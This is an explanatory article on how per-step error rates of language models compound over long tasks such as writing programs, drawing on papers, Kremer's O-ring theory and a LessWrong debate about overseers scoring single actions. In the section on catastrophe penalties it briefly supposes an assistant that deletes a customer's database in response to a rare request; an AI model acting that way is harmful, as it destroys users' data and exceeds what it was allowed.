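# How errors at single steps determine the value of a long AI task such as programming

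## Policies, steps, errors and the value of the result

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a long task depends on how often it errs at a single step and on how one error affects the finished work. A single error has little effect in many kinds of work, but in programming one missing bracket can keep a whole program from running, because a computer carries out the program literally. The average quality of the pieces of code a system writes is therefore not enough to establish whether a user can rely on the system, even if the pieces are right 99% of the time.

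The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. They write in tokens, which are short strings of characters (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the procedure. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

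### The policy as a table

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output for everything the system may observe. A language model observes the request and the text so far. One can picture its policy as a table with a row for each such observation and a column for each token, where the probabilities in each row add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks for a function in Python, a common programming language, that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. Two rows of the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

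| Text so far | `>` | `>=` | `<` | `b` | all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a if a` | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.004 |
| `return a if a > b else` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the first row, both `>` and `>=` lead to a correct function, since it doesn't matter which number the function returns when the two are equal. The sign `<` leads to a function that runs without an error message but returns the smaller number. If all the tokens in the last column are also wrong, the model has a 1% chance of error in each row.

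The real table is too large to write out. The OpenAI vocabulary o200k_base has 200,019 tokens, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), so texts of two tokens alone would need about 40 billion rows. The model computes each row when it reaches the corresponding text. The idea of a table is still useful because it separates what a system tends to do from what it did in one run. Two runs on the same request sample from the same table but may produce different programs, only one of which works.

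The usual symbol for a policy is π. The probability that the model writes a particular response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

### Steps, errors and error rates

A step is one output of the policy. Whoever counts the steps chooses how much text makes up one output, which may be a character, a token, a tool call (a command the model gives to another program, for example to run a test) or an entire subtask. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models, describes two widely used conventions, one that treats each token as an action and one that treats the full response as an action.

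An error is a step that someone who knows what the program has to do would reject, so a different but equally good token is not an error. Errors vary in severity. A misspelled word in a comment does almost no harm because the computer ignores comments, but writing `<` instead of `>` is a fatal error, which means it ruins the whole result if nobody repairs it.

The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability that a step is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. Published error rates do not always include that condition. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a series of words, and the models had to look up each word's number in a list and add it to a running total. They counted a step as accurate if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that previous total was wrong. For example, if a model has a total of 57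 when the true total is 75, and it adds 10 to get 67, the step counts as correct although the total is still wrong. This is a reasonable measure of how well a model adds, but the error rate it gives is not ε, and someone who needs the final total cannot simply substitute one for the other. Sinha and colleagues also distinguish a step from a turn, which is one exchange with the model and may contain many steps, so an error rate per turn is different from both.

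The choice of unit alone can change an error rate several hundredfold. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 small Python problems, each of which asks for one function. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, the problems and their model solutions come to 91,427 bytes, which for this material is practically the number of characters, at 0.295 tokens per character. Treat all of that text as the work of one model, and suppose that the model got a single character wrong in each of 16 functions and made no other mistake. Averaged over all steps, its error rate is then:

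| Unit of counting | Units in the whole text | Wrong units | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| character | 91,427 | 16 | 0.02% |
| token | about 27,000 | 16 | 0.06% |
| function | 164 | 16 | 10% |

All three rates describe the same text with the same 16 mistakes in it. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of them.

Another drawback of tokens is that they differ between models. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) over eight kinds of text. For Python code, as for ordinary prose, the number of characters per token differed by about 20 to 50% between the tokenizers at the two extremes. Two models with the same error rate per token may therefore have different error rates per line of code.

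### A program and a thousand photographs

The value of a policy, U(π), is the expected worth of the finished result to the person who wants it, meaning the average worth of all the results the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. If a working program is worth 1,000 euros and a broken one nothing, and the system delivers a working one in six out of ten attempts, the expected worth of an attempt is 600 euros. When a result is either acceptable or worthless, as here, the value depends only on the task success rate, which is the share of whole attempts that end in an acceptable result.

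Han and Hu set up the training of language models in the same form. A reward function scores the complete response, and only the last token receives a reward.

To work out what a system with a given error rate is worth, suppose a model writes a program in 1,000 steps, one token per step. At HumanEval's ratio of about 3.4 characters per token, the program is about 3,400 characters long, as much text as six HumanEval problems with their solutions. At each step the model is right with probability 99%, given that it has made no mistake so far, so ε is 1% per token. We first assume that every error is fatal and that nobody repairs any.

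For some tasks, a system that gets each step right with probability 99% delivers 99% of the value of a perfect system. Suppose a system labels 1,000 unrelated photographs and the client pays the same sum for every correct label. If the system labels each photograph correctly with probability 99%, the client can expect 990 correct labels and gets 99% of the value, because an error on one photograph doesn't reduce the value of the other labels. This holds even if the errors cluster. A system that mislabels mainly photographs taken at night will do worse on some batches than on others, but the expected total is still 990 as long as its average accuracy is 99%.

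With the program, a fatal error at the twelfth token leaves 988 more tokens to write, and the program will not work however well the model writes them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that people might regard 99% accuracy on a benchmark of independent questions as a solved problem, but that a system with a 1% error rate per step can be expected to fail after only about 100 steps of a long task. Their test case was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With ten disks, the puzzle takes just over 1,000 moves, about as many as the program has tokens.

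The assumption that every error is fatal is a severe simplification. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explicitly assumes, for one of its calculations, that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is correct, and that each step fails independently of the others. Real programs can tolerate some errors. A program with a faulty print function may be worth most of its price to someone who never prints. Meyerson and colleagues concede that large real tasks may survive a handful of errors, but defend their choice of puzzle by arguing that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any. Much actual work lies somewhere between the program in which every error is fatal and the independent photographs.

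### Linear and nonlinear

The value of the photograph labeller is linear in the policy. It is a weighted sum of output probabilities, so an error at one step lowers the value by the same amount whatever happens at the other steps. The value of the program writer is nonlinear, so how much an error lowers it depends on the other steps.

In a task with two steps, let p₁ be the probability that the first step is right and p₂ the probability that the second is right, given that the first was. If the steps are two photographs, each worth half the total, the value is (p₁ + p₂)/2. If they are the two tokens of a short program that needs both, the value is p₁ × p₂. When p₂ rises from 0.5 to 1, the value for the photographs rises by 0.25, whatever p₁ is. The value for the program rises by 0.5 if the first step is always right, by 0.05 if it is right one time in ten, and not at all if it is never right.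 The value lost to an error at the program's second step therefore depends on p₁, and a score that subtracts a fixed amount for that error will be wrong for most values of p₁. A 2018 forum argument about the limits of training AI systems on their average performance used programming as an example for this reason.

Whether value falls in proportion to the number of errors depends on what someone wants from the outputs, not on the outputs themselves. If a museum will publish its catalogue of photographs only when every label is correct, one wrong label blocks publication, just as one error can make a program fail. Researchers who study the automatic labelling of data have separate measures for users who want as many correct labels as possible and users who need every label to be correct. *Learning Gradient Boosted Multi-label Classification Rules* (2020) defines both. The Hamming loss is the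 fraction of all labels that are wrong. The subset 0/1 loss is the fraction of examples with at least one wrong label, so an example with one wrong label out of twenty counts as much as an example with twenty.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines how much two such measures can differ on the same outputs. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers in two ways. One score counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. The other, the token edit distance, counted roughly how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. As the answers grew longer, the all-or-nothing score fell by about the same factor with each further digit, while the number of wrong tokens rose roughly in proportion to the length. Larger models also seemed to acquire arithmetic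 suddenly when judged by the all-or-nothing score, but improved smoothly when judged by the token edit distance. Researchers had not reported such sudden leaps in models that process images, which Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, explains by saying that people in that field do not use such harsh scores. When Schaeffer applied one to an image model, the leaps appeared there too. The formula behind the comparison assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues state that this assumption is false, though the pattern it predicts was roughly right.

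Counting the whole program as a single step, as in the second of the two conventions in *CPGD*, makes the value linear again, but this does not help much. The value is then the sum of each possible program's worth multiplied by its probability. However, the error rate of that one large step is the failure rate of the whole program, which the person deciding about the system did not know to begin with. People can easily measure error rates at the small steps, but they pay for the finished result, and its value is not a linear function of those error rates.

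### Who needs the answer

People who deploy agents (AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision) have to decide whether a system may work alone through the night or needs someone to check it every hour. They usually have an average score to go by, or a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A success rate of 99% per step may sound safe but be useless for a long task. Sinha and colleagues also point out that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can complete, so someone who watches only the scores on short tasks may wrongly dismiss a new model as a trivial improvement.

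Common methods for training agents use a linear approximation of the value. Han and Hu show that the objective behind two widely used algorithms is, up to a constant, this approximation taken at the current policy. Improving the approximation improves the value itself only while the new policy stays close enough to the old one.

The average error rate can mislead people who divide a task among several agents. *LEAD* (2026) reports that on larger versions of Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places, the OpenAI models o4-mini and GPT-5.2 had error rates near zero at most steps and above 50% at a few. Anyone who divides such a task based on one overall error rate ε will put the safeguards in the wrong places.

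The auditors, regulators and company safety staff who certify systems as safe may hear that a system does something dangerous in fewer than one output in 10,000. To judge whether that rate is low enough, they have to ask what counts as an output, how many outputs the system will produce in use, and whether one dangerous output is enough to do the damage.

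## Writing the value of a task as a function of the policy

The 2018 argument about programming comes from a comment on zhukeepa's post *Paul's research agenda FAQ* on the forum LessWrong. The agenda belongs to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was looking for a way to train powerful AI assistants that always try to help the people they work for. In his plan, an overseer (a person or system that scores the AI's outputs during training) rates each action as it comes, on something like a scale from 1 to 5. Zhukeepa considers the objection that such an assistant might make many subtle mistakes that add up to a catastrophe. The reply is that people make such mistakes too, and that the plan aims only at an assistant that doesn't try to cause a catastrophe. The commenter makes a more mathematical objection, which is that ratings of single actions combine into an average, but the value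 of a program is not an average over its steps.

### An average and a worst case

The commenter writes a policy as π: O → ΔA, where O is the set of everything the AI may observe, A is the set of its possible outputs, and ΔA is the set of probability distributions over those outputs. The policy table has a row for each observation in O and a column for each output in A, and the value U depends on the whole table.

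No overseer can inspect the whole table, so overseers score samples from it. That gives the average performance:

V(π) = Σ p(o) × π(a|o) × f(o, a)

The sum runs over all observations o and all outputs a. The distribution p gives the frequency of each observation, π(a|o) is the probability that the AI responds to o with a, and f(o, a) is the score for that response. Only π(a|o) depends on the policy. The other two factors are fixed weights, so V is linear in the policy for any p and f the overseer chooses.

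Two tokens determine whether the Python function that returns the larger of two numbers works. Suppose the overseer gives 1 point for an acceptable token and 0 for a wrong one, and both rows of the table count equally. A model that is right 99% of the time in each row has an average score of 0.99, and its function works 98% of the time, so the score is a good guide to the success rate. Of two poor models, one might be right half the time in each row, while the other is always right in the first row and never in the second. Both have an average score of 0.5, but the first model produces a working function in a quarter of its attempts and the second never does.

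Christiano's plan asks for more than a good average. It also requires the AI to avoid catastrophes, so the commenter considers a second approximation:

V(π) = average performance − max c(o, π(o))

The function c measures how dangerous the AI's behaviour is on one observation, and the formula subtracts the largest value of c over all observations. This subtraction greatly lowers the score of an assistant that would delete a customer's database in response to one rare request, even though that request hardly affects the average. The commenter grants that the extra term handles some nonlinear values.

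The worst and average error rates per token don't show how errors accumulate over a whole program. Suppose two systems each write a 1,000-token program that any error would break. One has an error rate of 0.1% at a single token and is otherwise perfect, while the other has an error rate of 0.1% at every token. The worst error rate is 0.1% for both systems, and their average error rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the first system produces a working program 99.9% of the time, and the second 37% of the time.

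The commenter sees no good argument that, for every U, it is easy to find p, f and c such that an AI that approximately maximises V does nearly as well as one that approximately maximises U. The comment lists four kinds of case in which the approximation should fail.

In one of them, some decisions are much more important than others and people can tell in advance which ones. This is the weakest case, because a weighted sum can give those decisions more weight. If one step of a program sends a payment, the overseer can score it a thousand times as heavily as a step that prints a greeting. The commenter concedes that importance sampling, which draws the important decisions more often than they occur and corrects the average accordingly, may be enough here. A difficulty remains because the formula treats p as fixed, while in reality the AI's own behaviour influences what it observes next.

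In another kind of case, such as programming, the importance of a decision depends on earlier ones. A bad character matters if the program has been correct up to that point, but not if it already contains a syntax error. The remaining two kinds of case involve coordination. An AI may have to act the same way on similar observations so that other AIs can predict what it will do and coordinate with it. Or it may consist of several copies that have to end up at the same point, or at different points.

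The commenter argues that if the overseer scores whole episodes instead of single actions, the value will still be nonlinear in the performance on each episode, because an overseer can judge only short episodes efficiently. For example, the overseer might score each 1,000-token program as one episode. If a product needs 50 such programs and all of them must work, a 90% success rate per program gives a working product only 0.5% of the time, provided the programs fail independently.

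The commenter's point requires both that U is nonlinear and that the AI only approximately maximises the average score. An AI that never makes a mistake maximises both the average score and the value of the program, so an overseer who could train it to perfection would lose nothing by using the average. But a system with an error rate of 1% per token comes within 1% of the best possible average score, and the value it delivers on a long program is close to zero. Christiano replied that the overseer can allow for dependence between steps when setting the scores, which moves the difficulty to the overseer.

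### When every step must be right

Assume again that every error is fatal and that nobody repairs any. The program then works only if all 1,000 tokens are right. The first token is right with probability 1 − ε₁. Among the runs in which it is right, a share of 1 − ε₂ also have a correct second token, so both are right with probability (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂). Repeating this up to the last token gives the value of the policy:

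U = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε₁₀₀₀) = Π(1 − εᵢ)

This counts a working program as 1.

The product does not require errors at different steps to be independent, because each εᵢ is conditional on the earlier steps being free of errors. If a model gets worse as the text grows, its values of εᵢ are larger towards the end, and the formula is still exact.

Without this condition, multiplying the success rates of the steps can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a task has two steps, and each is wrong in 10% of all runs. The product is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The true success rate is 90% if the two errors always occur in the same runs, and 80% if they never do. This range widens with the number of steps. When each of 1,000 steps is wrong in 0.1% of all runs, the success rate may be anywhere from zero to 99.9%, depending on how the errors are distributed over the runs.

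Unconditional error rates alone are enough to calculate a minimum success rate. Every failed run contains at least one error, so the share of runs that fail cannot exceed the sum of the error rates at all steps. If those rates add up to 5%, at least 95% of runs succeed, regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

With all other steps held fixed, U is a constant multiplied by 1 − εᵢ, so it is linear in each εᵢ alone but not in several together. If a task has two steps and each is right half the time, perfecting one raises U from 0.25 to 0.5, but perfecting both raises it to 1.

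The same holds for the full table of probabilities, where several programs may be correct. U is a sum over all programs that work, and each program contributes the product of its 1,000 entries in the table. In the small Python function, the model writes `>` with probability 0.95 and `>=` with probability 0.04. If it finishes correctly 99% of the time after either sign, the value is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.99, or about 0.98. No row of the table occurs twice in one program, because the text so far is longer at every step. U is therefore linear in each row when the other rows are fixed.

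### From worthless to nearly perfect

If the error rate is the same at every token, the product becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of tokens. For the program of 1,000 tokens this gives:

| Error rate per token (ε) | nε | Share of programs that work | Straight-line estimate (1 − nε) | Expected worth of a 1,000-euro program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.00004 | below zero | 4 cents |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.007 | below zero | 7 euros |
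| 0.1% | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 368 euros |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 606 euros |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 905 euros |

A client who paid the same total for 1,000 correctly labelled photographs would get between 990 and 999.9 euros' worth of correct labels over the same range of error rates. The system in the top row would need about 23,000 attempts on average to produce a working program.

The shape of the curve depends on nε, the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. When ε is small, (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to e^(−nε), where e is about 2.718. This function is almost flat when nε is large, so for a program of 1,000 tokens, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the expected value by less than 7 euros. Halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% adds 239 euros. Halving it from 0.01% to 0.005% adds only 46 euros, because most programs already work. Halving the error rate helps most when it raises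 the success rate from 25% to 50%, which at this length happens when the error rate falls from about 0.14% to 0.07%.

When nε is small, the straight line 1 − nε is a good approximation, and it never falls short of the true success rate by more than (nε)²/2. At an error rate of 0.01%, the line gives 90% and the exact formula gives 90.5%. The line is the kind of average score the commenter describes, with the program's full value deducted for every error. It works well as long as few programs contain more than one error. At higher error rates, it deducts the value several times for the same program. At an error rate of 0.1%, the average deduction equals the full value of one program, so the line gives a value of zero although 37% of the programs work. Between its nearly straight part and its flat part, the curve bends so much that no single straight line approximates it well.

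The same model can be at opposite ends of the curve on tasks of different lengths. With an error rate of 1% per token, it almost never completes the 1,000-token program, but it writes a 10-token line correctly 90.4% of the time, close to the 90% given by the straight line. An average score is adequate for such short pieces of code because it is reliable only when the error rate multiplied by the number of steps in the actual task is well below 1.

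The table also assumes that the conditional error rates εᵢ are all equal, which gives the highest success rate for a given average. An average of 0.05%, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, gives a success rate of 61%. If the model instead gets one token wrong half the time and all the others right, the average is the same but the success rate is 50%. With an average of 0.5%, the even spread gives 0.7%, while ten tokens at 50% and 990 perfect ones give 0.1%. Models' error rates on puzzles like Checkers Jumping are very uneven, so a calculation from the average can easily be too optimistic.

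### What it is worth to fix one step

Someone who wants to improve the program writer may ask how much value there is in eliminating the errors at one step. With the other steps unchanged, the factor 1 − εᵢ becomes 1, so the gain is εᵢ multiplied by the probability that all other steps are right:

gain from fixing step i = εᵢ × Π(1 − εⱼ), with the product taken over all steps j other than i

If every token has an error rate of 1%, making one token perfect adds about 0.04 cents to the expected value of the 1,000-euro program. If every token has an error rate of 0.01%, the same change adds 9 cents. The second repair removes an error that is a hundred times rarer, but it is worth about two hundred times as much. An average score would rank the two repairs in the opposite order because it depends only on how often the error occurs.

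Relative gains are easier to work with because fixing a step multiplies U by 1/(1 − εᵢ), whatever the error rates of the other steps. Fixing a step that fails half the time doubles the value, and fixing one that fails 1% of the time raises it by about 1%. If all errors are fatal and all repairs cost the same, a developer who can perfect only one step should choose the one with the highest error rate. Whether that repair is worth its cost depends on the absolute gain, and doubling a value of 4 cents adds only 4 cents.

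Economists have used the same formula since 1993, when Michael Kremer published his O-ring theory of economic development, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's production function, a product requires n tasks, each worker i has a quality qᵢ between 0 and 1, and expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. The quality qᵢ is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's task. The function also covers errors that only reduce the product's value, since a quality of 0.95 may describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty or one who always lowers the value by 5%. Kremer assumed that workers make mistakes independently, but the formula does not need this assumption if it uses conditional error rates.

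One of Kremer's results about matching workers also applies to AI systems. Suppose a firm has four systems and has to produce two programs, each with two parts that must both be right. Two of the systems get a part right 90% of the time, and the other two 50%. If each program gets one good and one poor system, the firm can expect 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 working programs. If the two good systems work on one program and the two poor ones on the other, it can expect 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. The average error rate is the same in both arrangements. Good work is worth more when the rest of the work is also good, so firms have a reason to put their best workers on the same product.

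### How long a task can be

The product formula can also answer the question of how long a task may be if it is to succeed with probability s. With a constant error rate, the longest such task has H steps, where (1 − ε)ᴴ = s. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

H = ln s / ln(1 − ε),

a formula that Sinha and colleagues published under the same assumptions of a constant error rate and no repairs. In tokens, rounded to the nearest whole number, the lengths are:

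| Error rate per token | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

The length is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, so a system with half the error rate can handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate. The length also depends heavily on the required success rate. Someone who needs 99% instead of 50% has to accept tasks about 69 times shorter. A client who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should therefore give tasks of only about 10 tokens to a system that people describe as able to complete 693-token tasks because it completes half of them.

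These lengths are compatible with Meyerson and colleagues' estimate that a system with a 1% error rate fails after about 100 steps. That figure is the average position of the first error, 1/ε. Half the runs contain an error by about the 69th step, but a minority go much longer without one, which raises the average to 100.

Solving the formula for the error rate shows that a task of length n with a success rate of s requires an error rate of 1 − s^(1/n), or roughly −ln s / n. For the program of 1,000 tokens, a success rate of 50% requires an error rate of about 0.07% per token. A success rate of 90% requires about 0.01%, and 99% requires about 0.001%, or one error in 100,000 tokens. At that last rate, a system would probably make no errors in a test of a few thousand tokens, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a system with an error rate several times higher.

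### Outputs that have to match

The commenter's simplest example of a nonlinear value is an AI that has to output the same thing on two observations, a and b. Unlike the earlier program, where one could call each token right or wrong, this example doesn't require any wrong outputs.

Suppose two copies of a model write two parts of a program at the same time, and neither sees the other's text. One part saves dates to a file and the other part reads them. Each copy may put the day first or the month first, and the program works if both make the same choice. The first copy receives observation a and puts the day first with probability p. The second receives observation b and does so with probability q. If they choose independently, the value is

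U = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term is the probability that both copies put the day first, and the second is the probability that both put the month first. U is 1 if both copies always put the day first or both always put the month first. If each copy chooses between the two orders with equal probability, U is only 0.5. A reviewer who saw just one of the two parts would find nothing wrong and record an error rate of zero.

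No average score can reproduce these values. A score that is linear in p and q gives the two matching combinations (both day first, both month first) the same total as the two mismatched ones, but the actual totals are 2 and 0.

The catastrophe term helps here because it can make the value lower when the two copies choose differently. Let both observations be equally frequent, let f give 3 points for putting the day first and 1 for putting the month first, and let c be twice the probability of putting the day first. The average score is 1 + p + q, and the term subtracts twice the larger of p and q, so the value is 1 minus the difference between p and q. This is correct if each copy always makes the same choice on the same observation, but wrong if the copies choose at random. With p = q = 0.5, a pair whose programs fail half the time gets a full score of 1. A more complicated c can penalise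 random choices as well.

A much simpler solution is for the overseer to decide that dates start with the day and give points only for dates written that way. The average score still doesn't equal U, but an AI that maximises the average score also maximises U, which is all the commenter asked for. Examples like this one count against the commenter when the overseer knows which outputs have to match and can pick a convention for them, but they support the commenter when a large program depends on hundreds of conventions that nobody has listed.

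### One coin or many

The two copies also show what it means for a value to be linear. A policy that always puts the day first and one that always puts the month first can be mixed equally in two ways. A single coin toss before the work starts can decide which policy both copies follow. The copies then always match, so the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the average of the two policies' values. Alternatively, each copy can toss its own coin when it reaches the date. Every probability in the table is then 0.5, and the value is 0.5.

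If a single coin toss picks a whole policy at the start, the expected value of the mixture is w × U(π₁) + (1 − w) × U(π₂) for any task, where w is the probability of picking the first policy. This is linear in w. If each copy tosses its own coin instead, the value in the date example is w² + (1 − w)², which is not linear in w. Calling U nonlinear in the policy means that averaging the entries of two policies' tables doesn't in general average their values.

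*Buridan's ass in coordination games*, a July 2018 LessWrong post by jessicata, uses this difference to analyse a game in which two players must choose the same option. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle in which a donkey starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. If a player's probability of choosing one option changes continuously from below a half to above a half, it must be exactly a half at some point. At that point, two players who choose independently match only half the time. The post's solution is shared randomness, where both players base their choices on the same random number.

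A language model makes a new random draw for every token, but a single model that writes both parts of the program in order can still avoid the mismatch. If it puts the day first in one part, that choice is in the text it reads when it writes the other, so the earlier draw serves as the shared coin. Two copies working in parallel have no such record unless someone gives both the same written instructions.

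### Counting visits instead of probabilities

The value of the 1,000-token program can become linear again if we describe the policy by how often the system reaches each situation and produces each output there, rather than by the probabilities in the table. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard name for this list of frequencies, the state-action occupancy measure. Any sum of rewards for single actions is linear in these frequencies, because its expected value is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected number of times the system receives it.

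For this to work with the program, the description of the situation (the state) must include whether the text already contains an error. Let yᵢ be the share of all runs in which the first error occurs at step i. With an error rate of 1% per token, the first error occurs at step 1 in 1% of all runs, at step 100 in 0.37%, and at step 1,000 in only 0.00004%, since few runs get that far without one. Every first error costs the whole program, and every later error costs nothing. The value is therefore

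U = 1 − (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀₀₀),

which is a weighted sum with the same weight for each step. This takes care of the commenter's example of a bad character in a program that already has a syntax error. The character has one price if the program was intact and another if it was already broken.

The frequencies of first errors, yᵢ, now include the multiplication, since each equals the conditional error rate εᵢ times the share of runs still intact at step i. An improvement at the first step therefore raises the frequencies of first errors at all later steps. Dividing yᵢ by the share of intact runs recovers εᵢ, just as division recovers the probabilities from the frequencies for any policy that Zhang and colleagues consider.

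To penalize an error by the right amount, an overseer has to know whether it was the first one. That is easy if the first error is a missing bracket, which the computer reports as soon as someone tries to run the program, and hard if it is a `<` in place of `>`, which may go unnoticed for months. The visit frequencies also depend on the policy, so if training changes the model's behaviour early in the program, frequencies measured before training no longer apply. The average score doesn't account for this change because its distribution p is fixed.

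Some values remain nonlinear even in the visit frequencies. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that should explore its surroundings as evenly as possible, and one that should visit situations about as often as a human demonstrator did. In both cases the value of one more visit depends on how the other visits are distributed, so no fixed reward per action gives the right total. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, gradual improvement can still reach the best policy for a broad class of such values, even though the problem is not convex in the policy (an average of two good policies may be worse than either).

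Visit frequencies are not enough to determine the value for the two copies that write dates. Each copy puts the day first in half of all runs, whether the copies share one coin or toss one each. But the programs work every time with a shared coin and half the time with separate coins, so no function of these frequencies, linear or not, can give the right value for both cases. The frequencies would have to cover the two choices jointly. An operator can achieve this by letting the copies work one after the other, so that the second reads the first one's file before it writes. A mismatch is then an ordinary error at a single step, with its own conditional error rate, and the product formula applies again.

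## Finding out which errors ruin the result

A real program can still work despite some errors. The product formula is still exact if each εᵢ is the probability that step i introduces a fatal error, given that no earlier step has. If a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong but only one error in ten is fatal, the fatal error rate is 0.1% per token. The 1,000-token program then works 37% of the time, instead of almost never.

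### One character at a time

The Python function below adds up the prices in an order, in cents. Every customer has a number, and the function gives the total only to the customer who owns the order.

```python
# Total of an order, in cents
def total(order, user):
    if user == order["owner"]:
        s = 0
        for price in order["prices"]:
            s += price
        return s
```

Changing or deleting one character can have very different effects:

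| Change | Class of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `Total` becomes `Totel` in the first line | harmless | none |
| the colon after `user)` disappears | caught at once | Python reports a syntax error and runs nothing in the file |
| `s += price` becomes `s += prize` | crash at run time | the function stops with an error message at the first price |
| `s += price` becomes `s = price` | silently wrong answer | the function returns the last price instead of the total |
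| `==` becomes `>=` | security hole | customers with a higher number than the owner can also see the total |

The syntax error does the most damage to the program, since it stops even unrelated functions in the same file from running. It is also the easiest to repair, because Python's error message gives the line where parsing failed. The misspelled `prize` causes an error only when the function reaches that line, so an empty order still gives a total of zero. The missing plus sign is harder to notice because the function still gives the right answer for every order with a single item. Tests in which customers look up their own orders don't reveal the security hole. It is dangerous even though it rarely shows up in ordinary use, because attackers look for such flaws.

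The LessWrong commenter's example was a wrong character that makes a program crash. A crash is often the least harmful result of an error because people can see it. If a shop uses the version with the missing plus sign, a customer who orders one item for 20 euros and then another for 30 pays 30 euros instead of 50. After 50 such orders the shop has lost 1,000 euros, the full worth of the working program, and it keeps losing money until somebody checks the totals. With the version that crashes, the shop finds out at the first order. A silently wrong program can therefore be worth less than nothing, which a scale from 0 (broken) to 1 (working) doesn't capture. Crashes are more harmful where a program has to keep running, for instance when it controls an aircraft.

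### How often small changes do harm

In *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing*, Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas made small random changes to programs in ten popular languages and recorded whether the errors were detected when the program was compiled (translated into a form the computer can run) or when it ran. Languages with weak type systems, which do little to check that data is the right kind for an operation, were significantly more likely to let the damaged programs compile and run. Typing errors went undetected at a rate of 36% in PHP, compared with 8% in C++ and 10% in C#. The same number of errors per character can therefore be much more dangerous in one language than in another.

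In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly changed larger units in 22 programs by copying a statement to another place, deleting one, or swapping two. They did this both in the source code and in the assembly code, the elementary instructions that a compiler produces from it. For each program they generated at least 200 distinct variants with each kind of change, and they changed only code that the program's tests ran. A change counted as harmless if the variant compiled and passed all the tests. On average 36.8% of the changes were harmless, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also concluded that Java programs inherently tolerate such changes, and found that the tolerance depends on the language construct and the region of code.

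Schulte and colleagues present this as evidence against the common belief that software is brittle, but nearly two thirds of single changes broke something. If ten random changes each had an independent 36.8% chance of being harmless, all ten would be harmless only about once in 20,000 attempts.

One of the 22 programs was bubble sort, a simple method of putting numbers in order. With tests that checked the output, about 27% of the changes to it were harmless. When the researchers required only that the program compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of the variants passed. So about 15% of the changes stopped the program from compiling or made it crash, while nearly 60% let it run to the end and produce a wrong result. Counting only compile failures and crashes would therefore miss about four in five of the harmful changes. That share comes from one small program and may not hold for others.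 It would probably be lower for random typing errors, which would cause more syntax errors than moving whole statements does.

For the same reason, *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which tests language models on programs for industrial controllers, scores compilation separately from behaviour.

### What the tests could not detect

The share of changes that count as harmless depends on the tests. Schulte and colleagues used two independent sets of tests to check changes to the assembly code of oggenc, a program that compresses audio. The share was 22% with one set and 72% with the other. It averaged 27% for four small sorting programs with complete tests and 44% for everyday software, whose tests ran only about 38% of the code. The researchers point out that more than 20% of changes were harmless even under thorough tests, so poor tests can't be the only reason changes appear harmless.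 Poor tests probably explain part of the difference between the sorting programs and the everyday software.

The researchers examined by hand 35 variants of bubble sort that had passed the tests, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces and line breaks they printed, ten changed internal variables without consequences, and six did unnecessary work. The tests did not measure speed or memory use, so a variant could be slower and still count as harmless. Nobody reviewed variants of the larger programs by hand.

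Another of their experiments shows that variants that pass the same tests can differ in ways that matter. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, set aside a test for each bug, and generated 5,000 variants per program that passed all the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a test they had set aside, so a random change had repaired a bug that the remaining tests didn't cover. The same gaps in the tests would also hide changes that made a program worse.

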